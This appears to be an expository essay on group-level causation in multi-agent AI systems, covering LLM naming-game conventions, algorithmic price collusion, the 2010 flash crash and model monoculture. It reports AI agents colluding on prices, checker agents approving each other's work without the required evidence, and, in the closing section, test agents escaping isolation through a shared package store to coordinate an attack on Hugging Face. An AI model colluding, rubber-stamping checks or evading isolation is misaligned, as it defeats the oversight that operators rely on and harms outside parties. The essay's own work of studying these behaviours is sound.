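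With the whole alphabet, however, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had met anyone. Isolated copies would have looked as if they shared a convention, when the common cause was their weights. The better evidence comes from games with only two names, Q and M, where single agents had no clear favourite:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
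| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

If 24 isolated agents each chose Q or M with equal probability, they would all agree about once in 8 million tries. Shared weights also can't explain why some Claude groups agreed on M and others on Q, since every agent was the same model. The difference must have come from what happened in the early encounters.

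Flint Ashery and colleagues call the groups' preference for M a collective bias. The evidence for it is strong in the three Llama models but weak in Claude, where the split was 26 to 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

### How a preference appears by the third encounter

The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. In the first encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent has no memory and is about equally likely to choose either name. In the second, it repeats its choice 99.4% of the time if it matched its partner's and switches 97.3% of the time if it didn't. Across the four possible memories, the chance of choosing M is still close to even, at 48.7%.

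By the third encounter the two names are no longer interchangeable. The table shows how often an agent chooses the name that its last partner used:

| First two encounters | If that name was M | If that name was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If the eight histories are equally common, the agent now chooses M 56.3% of the time. Agents that have had two mismatches account for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%. From then on, agents meet M and match on it more often, which makes them more likely to repeat it.

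The agents are unbiased only while their memories are empty. Giving a single agent an invented history of two mismatches would reveal the preference without running a group. Collective bias is therefore not strongly emergent, since it follows from how individual agents respond to their memories. But predicting the result also requires knowing how common each memory will be, which depends on the group's interactions. Extrapolating from the second encounter, for example, would have slightly favored Q.

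Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned this into a theory of large groups. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model is to choose each name for each memory, so they could simulate large groups without running the model every time. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ will have memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$, then

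$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

The sum counts agents that arrive at memory $k$, and the last term counts those that leave it. The equation doesn't track which agent has which memory, so it describes the group with macro variables. But it requires the share of agents with each memory, not just the share using each name.

Interaction sometimes reversed the agents' initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Chance matters less as groups grow, and above a threshold size every group that agreed chose the same name. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the model's weights determine which name wins, but the agents still have to interact to reach it.

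### Overturning a convention

To test how stable a convention was, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one name. They then added committed agents, which always used the other name, and looked for the critical mass, the smallest number of them that would convert the whole group.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
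| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The stronger convention, M, was harder to overturn in all three Llama models. Claude, whose bias was doubtful anyway, showed no difference. The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Comparisons with Llama 3 need some caution because its agents remembered only three encounters and each test had three runs instead of ten.

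In comparable experiments with people, the convention changed once committed members made up between 21% and 25% of the group, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Claude's result fits that range, but the critical mass for language models depends on the model, the two conventions and the direction of change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) estimated it for every pairing of eight names in large groups. For one pair, a committed 3% of a group of DeepSeek agents could replace the first name with the second, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

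### Does the convention do anything that the encounters don't?

Filling every agent's memory with matches on one name is an intervention on the group's convention. In three of the four models, otherwise identical groups kept using whichever name they began with, Q or M, so changing the convention changed what the agents did next. The intervention is unambiguous because there is only one way for every agent to remember nothing but matches on M.

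But the convention affects an agent only through the choices of its partners. Let $a_{t+1}$ be an agent's next choice, $m_t$ its memory and $s_t$ the share of the group using M. Then

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid m_t, s_t) = P(a_{t+1}\mid m_t).$$

Once we know the agent's memory, knowing the state of the group adds nothing to the prediction. An agent that met a script repeating M would behave just like an agent in a group that used M. But the group can still be a cause, because a cause can work through an intermediate step, and here the group's past choices determine which encounters the agent has. If we counted only the encounters as causes, we would also have to rule out the posted price in the ten-agent market, which affects an agent only through what the agent reads on the display.

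A harder problem for the convention is whether the share of agents using a name is the right variable. The figures for Llama 3.1 show that it can fail. Imagine two groups that have each played two rounds, with every agent taking part once per round:

- In the first group, half the agents matched on M both times, and the other half matched on Q both times.
- In the second group, every encounter was a mismatch, and every agent switched names between rounds.

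In both groups, exactly half the agents used M in each round. In the next round, about 50% of the first group will choose M, compared with 70% of the second. Setting the share using M to one half is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on who met whom.

### Hubs and neighbours

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of who meets whom in simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The simulations used recorded responses from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and each agent could meet only certain partners in a network.

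The network, which determined which agents could meet, rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In one, groups of 10,000 agents always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but 95% of the groups chose "he" when each agent had only four fixed partners.

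The clearest evidence that neighbours matter comes from an experiment in which Llama 3.1 agents chose between "young" and "old". Groups of 1,000 or more never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed partners. Passaro and colleagues then kept four partners per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, and the groups never agreed. Reshuffling didn't change the agents' rules, so the agreement must have depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

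The position of committed agents matters too. On a network with a few highly connected agents, or hubs, the researchers measured the critical mass with committed agents in three kinds of position. The middle column gives the median over all models and words. The last column, worked out from how many partners agents have, converts it into the share of places in encounters that the committed agents fill:

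| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Approximate share of places in encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Most partners | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Fewest partners | 34.9% | 17% |

For example, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 partners each, while the average agent has 8.6. The best-connected agents therefore fill about 2.5% × 55 / 8.6, or 16%, of the places.

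The large differences between the three positions nearly disappear when we count encounters instead of agents. On a network with fewer hubs, the medians convert to between 12% and 13% of encounters for all three positions. This suggests that the share of encounters with a committed agent is a better macro variable than the share of agents who are committed. It still leaves out the agents' identities, just as Granovetter's distribution of thresholds left out who had which threshold.

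The rule may not hold for every model and word, even though the medians agree. A direct test would be to choose several sets of committed agents that fill the same share of encounters from different positions, and check whether they have the same effect. Even if they do, the share of encounters can't explain what happened in the "young" and "old" groups, where reshuffling left each agent's number of partners unchanged.

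### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be repeating what they learned in training about such experiments. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code trims an agent's list of names after a match, which makes further matches on that name more likely.

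*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that every model asked answered that it was playing against one opponent. If the agents had kept using their first successful name, as would make sense against one opponent, different pairs would have stuck with different names and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also would not explain why committed agents can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon the name Q unprompted.

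The reply is convincing about what happens in the groups, but less so about where the agents' rule came from. Training may well have taught them to repeat a success, and they can read in the prompt that matching is rewarded. But a Claude agent can't learn from either whether its group will settle on M or Q. Contamination matters less here than it would in a study of human society, because a rule learned from textbooks can still make an agent respond to its partners. To help distinguish recall from a response to incentives, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* proposes changing the payoffs of a familiar game so that the remembered result is no longer rewarded, then seeing whether the agents follow the new payoffs or the remembered script.

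Groups can agree without trimming lists. In the later simulations by Flint and colleagues, agents have no list to trim and can choose either word at every encounter, with a probability that depends only on memory. Nearly all the groups still agree.

Other researchers have had more mixed results. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 to 150 agents running on three smaller models. A listener answered only yes or no to a proposed word, and if it said yes, the program deleted all the other words from both agents' lists. According to the abstract, the groups always agreed, but Phi-3 agents at the least random setting still hadn't agreed when the simulation ended. Much of the agreement in this version comes from the deletion rule, which the prompt doesn't mention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory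 of Consensus* (2026), where agents played on networks, the median group was down to three or fewer names within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had reached a single name.

Apart from the committed agents, each group in these studies consisted of copies of a single model. Mixed groups could behave differently, because different models tend towards different conventions. For example, when choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents settle on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents settle on "his".

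### Replacing the members one by one

If a convention is a pattern in its own right, it should survive the departure of everyone who created it. The member-replacement test checks this. Researchers let a convention form, then replace one agent with a newcomer with an empty memory. They keep replacing agents one at a time, with more encounters in between, until no original member is left. If the convention survives, no particular agent was necessary to sustain it.

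The figures for Llama 3.1 suggest that a newcomer would almost always follow the group's convention after one encounter. It would choose M about half the time in its first encounter. In its second, it would choose M 97% of the time if the group used M, and Q 99.6% of the time if the group used Q.

Llama 3.1 would still be a poor choice for the full test. Its groups settle on M even when everyone starts with an empty memory, so M could survive a complete turnover because of the weights. Claude would be better, since its groups can settle on either name and keep it. Researchers could start some groups on M and others on Q, gradually replace every member, and check whether each group still used its original name. As a control, they could replace everyone at once, which should erase the difference between the groups. Replacing several agents at a time would show how much turnover a convention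 can survive.

None of the naming-game studies described here ran this test. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) introduces new agents, but each inherits an altered copy of an existing agent's prompt, so a habit could persist through copying even if the new agents learned nothing from the agents they met.

In the closest experiment, Cahyono (2026, *Sticky Collusion*) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and had fallen into the habit of approving it without the evidence their instructions required. Cahyono then replaced one member of each pair with an agent that had no memory of the habit. If the reward for approving had stopped, the remaining agent often kept the habit, but the newcomer never adopted it. If the reward continued, the habit often returned, even when the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit.

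In these pairs, one agent's memory was enough to sustain its own behaviour but not to pass it on without a reward. A naming convention should be easier to pass on, because matching a partner is always rewarded and no instruction forbids it. A newcomer to a group of 24 would also meet up to 23 agents that all used the same name, whereas Cahyono's newcomers met only one agent with the habit.

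## Do market-wide patterns cause what trading and pricing algorithms do?

Unlike the agents in the naming game, sellers and traders usually have a record of what their group is doing, because a website or an exchange posts the price. They produce the price, read it and act on it, which makes it the clearest example of a published aggregate. Every agent in the ten-agent market followed a fixed rule about the price, but most of the algorithms in this section learn their rules from experience or get them from a language model. This makes it harder to tell whether a high price causes the algorithms to keep it high or only reflects their rules.

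### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The classic experiments used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that set prices at the same moment, round after round. Each seller keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. There are 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the last round, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the seller updates one entry:

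$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation, α sets how far one experience moves the score, and δ is the weight on future profit. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a score of 6.00 that leads to a profit of 0.34 and a situation whose best score is 6.20 becomes 6.03. The seller usually charges the price with the highest score, but it also tries random prices, less often over time.

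Each unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers that each did the best they could in a single round would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. Calvano and colleagues measure where the actual profit $\bar\pi$ falls between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

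Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the settings studied most closely, it averaged 85%, falling to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The sellers had no instructions to cooperate and could not send each other messages, but their behavior took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High profits don't show that the sellers respond to each other, because sellers that had only learned badly might also earn them. So once both sellers had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round and let the other follow its table. In the earlier notation, this is do(p₁ = x), where p₁ is that seller's posted price.

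When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival cut its price too. If both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival's next price was about 13% lower, or roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, because the lower prices that followed cost the seller more than it had gained. Economists call such a response a punishment, and Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments supports them. After a small cut, both sellers went below the forced price, which is hard to explain if the market was only drifting back to its stable price.

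The posted price is therefore a cause of the rival's next move, but its effect depends on what the sellers have learned. Two sellers that have settled on 1.66 keep charging it, whereas if they have settled on 1.78 and one drops to 1.66, the other starts a price war.

### Does a high price hold itself up?

Most of the naming conventions sustained themselves once established, but prices forced on the sellers in the Q-learning market usually would not. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices, so forcing both prices down would change what they did for only a few rounds.

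Let $p_t$ be the pair of prices in round $t$, and $F$ the two sellers' tables taken together. Then

$$p_{t+1} = F(p_t), \qquad p^* = F(p^*).$$

"The high price" can mean the price posted in one round, $p_t$, or the lasting level to which prices return, $p^*$. Setting $p_t$ changes $p_{t+1}$, so the price in one round is a cause of the prices in the next. The lasting level is a result of the sellers' strategies. It depends only on $F$, so changing it permanently requires changing the tables.

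Strategies that punish price cuts depend on published prices. When Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory of past prices, the sellers could no longer punish price cuts, and profits were only slightly above what the coarse grid of prices would produce by itself.

The prices also shape the tables over a longer period, while the sellers are learning. Calvano and colleagues gave new partners to sellers that had already settled. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Every seller ran the same learning program before and after the swap, so similar code can't be what kept prices high. Each pair had developed its own arrangement from its own history of prices.

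### Sellers that run on a language model

Critics doubted that Q-learning would matter in practice because it took hundreds of thousands of rounds to train. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 sellers into a market with the same demand and costs for 300 rounds. Each seller could read both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales, profits and notes. The prompt set the goal of maximizing long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the rival was a program.

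Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, which they tested in February 2026.

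To find out why, they reset the runs to various early rounds and replaced one seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. They also had to erase the seller's other notes, and that alone might have affected the price. But inserting a sentence about undercutting the rival, with the same erasure, lowered the price by 0.038, so the content of the plan must matter. In both experiments the price history was the same as in the original run, so a seller's response depends on its plan as well as on the prices it reads.

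The evidence that these sellers respond to each other's prices is weaker. In a regression on the later rounds, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next round under the first prompt, and 0.002 under the second. The Q-learners that had settled on 1.78 responded to a forced cut by lowering their price by more than 0.20. The regression also doesn't establish that the rival's cut caused the one that followed. Since the software can reset a run and change a plan, it could also test this by changing the rival's last price, much like the forced cut in the Q-learning market.

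### What happens when the sellers differ

Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different pricing agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that such collusion is fragile, because real firms differ in their aims, data and software. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and the prompt set how far ahead each one should plan:

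| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient on a larger model, one on a smaller | 21% |

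The result on data access is the most informative about whether the price acts as a cause. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' access to each other's past prices, and the price rise shrank from 22% to 7% when one seller had less of this information than the other. This agrees with the result for Q-learners that had no memory. But a seller with less data may also be worse at finding a profitable price, so an inability to notice price cuts may not explain the whole reduction.

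The result for patience does not strongly support Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that a difference in time horizons disrupts coordination. The figure for a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one is 10%, close to halfway between the 22% for two patient sellers and the 0% for two short-sighted ones. We would see roughly the same figure if each seller followed its own instructions and the mismatch had no effect.

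They explain the failure against Q-learners by saying that the two kinds of program can't read each other's signals. But the runs lasted only 1,000 rounds, and Calvano's sellers needed hundreds of thousands. Even two Q-learners that had never played each other began at about 20% of the possible gain. The mixed pairs may therefore have failed because they had not played each other before, rather than because they were different kinds of program.

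How far these findings apply to real shops is still in dispute. Fish and colleagues concede that their market is simple and that they studied one fixed time horizon. They also point out that their sellers could communicate only through prices, while models in a simulation by the company Andon Labs had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Several airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have begun using generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say these systems are too recent to have produced much public data.

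The best field evidence concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only if all the local competitors had adopted it. They suggest that sellers may need similar software to coordinate. The finding would also make sense if the stations needed rivals that responded quickly to price changes, whatever software those rivals used.

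*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests remedies that change the sellers' instructions, make them expect to pay damages, or add another active participant to the market. None of these remedies sets the price directly, which makes sense if language-model sellers resemble the Q-learners, whose prices recovered after every forced cut.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. Staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives their findings. They focus on one firm's automated order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell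 at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That article, together with FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and the passages of the report that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, gives the following sequence:

| Time | In the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| Next nine minutes | High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly, absorb the early selling |
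| Next three minutes | They sell off what they have bought |
| Next minute and a half | They pass contracts back and forth among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise, then rise |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |

The program at the centre of this crash responded to trading volume, a published aggregate, and ignored the price. It therefore doesn't fit the usual description of a crash, in which falling prices cause selling and selling lowers prices. Volume can rise even if no new buyer appears, because the same contracts can change hands many times.

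A rough model shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose other trading contributes a volume of $V_0$ each minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times within the minute. Its sales $S_t$ then follow

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V_0 + k\,S_t).$$

With $k = 5$, sales settle at about 1.8 times 9% of $V_0$. They grow without limit only if $k$ is above 11. So the loop could plausibly have sped up the selling a good deal, but it could not have made sales grow without limit by itself unless reselling was extremely rapid.

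Other traders did watch the price, but *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every transaction and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is compatible with the regulators' account if, on ordinary days too, these firms sold off what they had accumulated. The same rules would then have produced an unusual result because the order was unusually large. An earlier version of the paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

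### Five seconds without trading

The five-second trading halt is the closest this case comes to an experiment. In slides published within weeks of the crash, the SEC (2010) dated the rebound in prices to the halt. The economy could not have improved in five seconds, so bad news about companies can't be the whole reason prices had fallen so far.

Prices rose after the halt while the big seller was selling faster than before, so the recovery can't be explained by the seller easing off. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, or roughly 2,600 a minute. If it completed the order by 2:51, it sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes, at about 7,000 a minute. The halt can't have removed much of the volume the program was tracking either, since it lasted five seconds and the program measured volume over a full minute. The change was on the other side of the market. According to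 the regulators, selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and more buyers came forward.

But the sequence doesn't prove that the halt caused the recovery. The safeguard stops trading when a cascade of further falls looks likely, so its timing depended on the prices it was supposed to affect. An intervention in Woodward's sense would have been independent of those prices. Prices that have just dropped steeply may rebound anyway as bargain hunters notice them, and nobody could run the afternoon again without the halt.

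It is also unclear which variable the halt changed. The halt stopped all trading but did not set the price. The pause gave people time to think and programs time to place new orders, and it showed everyone that something unusual was happening. Any of these effects could have brought the buyers back, and we can't separate them using a single event.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second trading pause had worked well that day but might be too short after major news. If so, "stop trading for five seconds" is an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on why the price is falling. Researchers could test this in a simulated market by copying its state at the moment of the halt, pausing trading in only one copy, and repeating the comparison for falls with different causes.

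### Cautious traders and two explanations for them

Learning algorithms can also keep trading profits high, and researchers have separated the effect of reacting to the price from the effect of the algorithms being alike. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that have private information about an asset and learn by reinforcement. Yang (2025), in slides discussing the paper, describes the setting as a repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed traders place orders alongside others who trade at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total. Large orders reveal what the informed traders know, so they all earn more if they all trade cautiously. But each could earn even more by trading slightly more aggressively than the rest.

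The simulated traders learned to stay cautious, and their profits remained above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms, which they called collusion through punishment threat and collusion through biased learning in an earlier version of the paper.

The punishment works through the price. No trader can see another's orders, but an unexpectedly large price movement suggests that somebody has traded too hard, and the others respond by trading hard themselves. The price is a cause here in the same way as in the Q-learning shops. Showing the traders a false price should set off a punishment even if they have all traded cautiously.

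Biased learning can produce the same high profits without any threat of punishment. Suppose a trader tries a large order, loses money through bad luck, and never tries one again. If every trader learns this way, they all become cautious and profits stay high. Fair Observer's *Artificial Intelligence* calls this mechanism "homogenized learning biases". It depends on the algorithms being similar, and a false price should not set off punishment.

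Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. This dispute is mostly about words, but the distinction between the mechanisms matters to it because only the first is collusion by Calvano's definition, which requires rewards and punishments.

### Do language-model traders herd?

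Herding can mean that traders copy one another, or just that they do the same thing at the same time. Only copying requires a trader to respond to the group. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tests, among other things, whether agents switch trading styles more readily when the other style has more followers. The agents trade simulated S&P 500 stocks in an assigned style and decide every ten trading days whether to switch. Overall, their switching agreed only partly with theories of how human investors behave, so it would be premature to assume that such agents follow the crowd as people do.

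The evidence for similarity is stronger. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a classic laboratory market in which human traders often create bubbles although they know what the asset is worth. Language-model traders varied less in their strategies than people do, which made these markets calmer, and they did not reliably produce large bubbles.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a compatible result in markets where language models trade alongside "noise traders" that buy and sell at random. It tested two Claude models and a Gemini model separately, so the language models in each market came from one family. As they replaced more of the noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's fair value. The comparison favors the models, because almost any trader that knew the fair value would do better than one trading at random.

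The study attributes the benefit to accurate shared information, and that condition is important. If $n$ traders each misjudge a value by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If 100 traders are each off by 5, their average is off by 0.5 when their errors are independent, but by about 4.5 when the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Similar traders quickly bring the price to whatever value they agree on, even if that value is wrong.

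Language-model traders may also do worse if nobody tells them the value. In a double auction, buyers and sellers post offers, and the price has to emerge from their trades. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of these traders approach the competitive price less well than markets of people.

To separate the effects of similarity and reaction, researchers could show traders in some markets a recorded price series, like the recorded messages proposed for the number game, and also vary whether the traders share a model. If traders shown the recorded series still sell together, but only when they all run on the same model, the shared model is the better explanation.

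## When many copies of one model act alike, is the fleet a cause?

Trading agents that run on the same language model may sell at the same time because they react to the price, or just because they are alike. The same question arises for any fleet (a large number of agents running on the same model). If shared weights and prompts are enough to make the agents act alike, the fleet's behaviour isn't a cause of what its members do.

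### A two-by-two test

To separate the two explanations, researchers can vary whether the agents are copies of one model or run on different models, and whether they can communicate.

A variant of the ten-agent market shows what to expect. Ten agents read an ambiguous headline, which each model has a 30% chance of reading as alarming. Copies of one model all read it the same way, while different models read it independently. Alarmed agents sell. If the price is on display, the 2% rule also applies, so five sales set off the rest. In a second version the agents are hesitant, so that each alarmed agent sells only 60% of the time. The table gives the probability that all ten end up selling:

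| Agents | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 30% | 30% |
| Different models | Below 0.001% | 15% |
| Hesitant copies | 0.2% | 25% |
| Hesitant different models | Below 0.001% | 2% |

Comparing copies with different models while the price is hidden reveals the common cause, since the agents have no way to affect one another. Comparing hidden and shown prices among different models reveals interaction, since those agents have no weights in common. To see whether the two combine, we ask whether showing the price makes more difference to copies than to different models. If $Y$ is the probability of a full sell-off,

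$$\text{combined effect} = (Y_{\text{copies, shown}} - Y_{\text{copies, hidden}}) - (Y_{\text{different, shown}} - Y_{\text{different, hidden}}).$$

This is about 23 percentage points for the hesitant agents. A shared reading of the headline and a visible price together make a full sell-off likely, but neither does alone.

For the agents that never hesitate, the combined effect is −15 points. Showing the price makes no difference to exact copies, because either all ten have already sold or none has. Each copy still follows the rule about the price, but the rule never changes what the copy does. A fleet of near-identical copies is therefore a poor place to look for interaction.

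Evidence of a common cause also depends on which outcome is measured. When the price is hidden, the sales of any two hesitant copies have a correlation of 0.51, compared with zero for different models. Looking only at whether all the copies sell could miss this correlation, because it is very rare for all of them to sell.

The mixed fleets should use models that the researchers also test in single-model fleets. Otherwise, a difference might only show that one model reacts more readily than the rest. Shared prompts and news are also common causes of the agents' behavior, and changing the model doesn't remove them. Agents in the "off" condition should receive recorded messages instead of none, so that they read a similar amount of text. Shuffling the records of a single fleet can't replace these comparisons, because a shared news feed can align agents' actions just as conversation can.

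### Copies that make the same mistakes

When the right answers are known, shared mistakes are a convenient measure of how alike copies are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of separate runs of the same model, with each agent working alone:

| Model | Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that ten copies are worth |
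|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| GLM4 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Llama | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| All four model families tested | 0.68 | 1.4 |

The last column rearranges the earlier formula for traders whose errors have correlation ρ. It shows that $n$ such agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. These agents had no contact, so their resemblance must come from what they shared: the model, the prompt and the questions.

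Ten honest agents trading in a prediction market were also worth about 1.4 forecasters, so trading seems to have made them little more alike. The comparison is rough, because the market figure includes groups where other agents were told to bet against the truth. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of its questions right, while a single agent got 70.2%. The study concludes that monoculture removed the benefit of coordination entirely. With a margin of error of 5.2 points, the result doesn't show that the market was worse than one agent, but there is no sign that it was better.

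Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tests the concern on forecasts, they argued that when several institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated. The correlations of 0.59 to 0.83 are high but not perfect, perhaps because language models generate text partly at random.

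Monoculture can do harm even when the decision-makers don't interact. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject the applicant about once in 400 cases. If they all use one model that gives them the same verdict on an applicant, this happens in 30% of cases. Each employer's error rate is 30% either way, so no employer could detect the difference from its own rate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

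So the fleet can be a cause of what happens to outsiders even if it has no effect on its own members. The applicant is out of work because all five employers' copies of the model rejected them, whichever did so first. But if one employer overruled its copy, the other four copies would still reject the applicant.

### How much agreement needs explaining?

Even a high correlation between models' errors may not mean that the models share anything. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on what researchers assume independence would look like and which models and questions they choose to include.

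For example, suppose two models never fail on easy questions and fail 60% of the time on hard ones, independently of each other. On a test that is half easy and half hard, each model fails 30% of the time. If their failures were independent across the whole test, both would fail on 9% of questions. Instead, both fail on 18%, which gives a correlation of 0.43. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation is zero.

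The two-by-two test reduces this problem because copies and different models face the same questions, but it doesn't remove every common cause. Jo notes that even separately trained models often give strikingly similar responses, so the gap between copies and different models measures only what copies share beyond what different models already share.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

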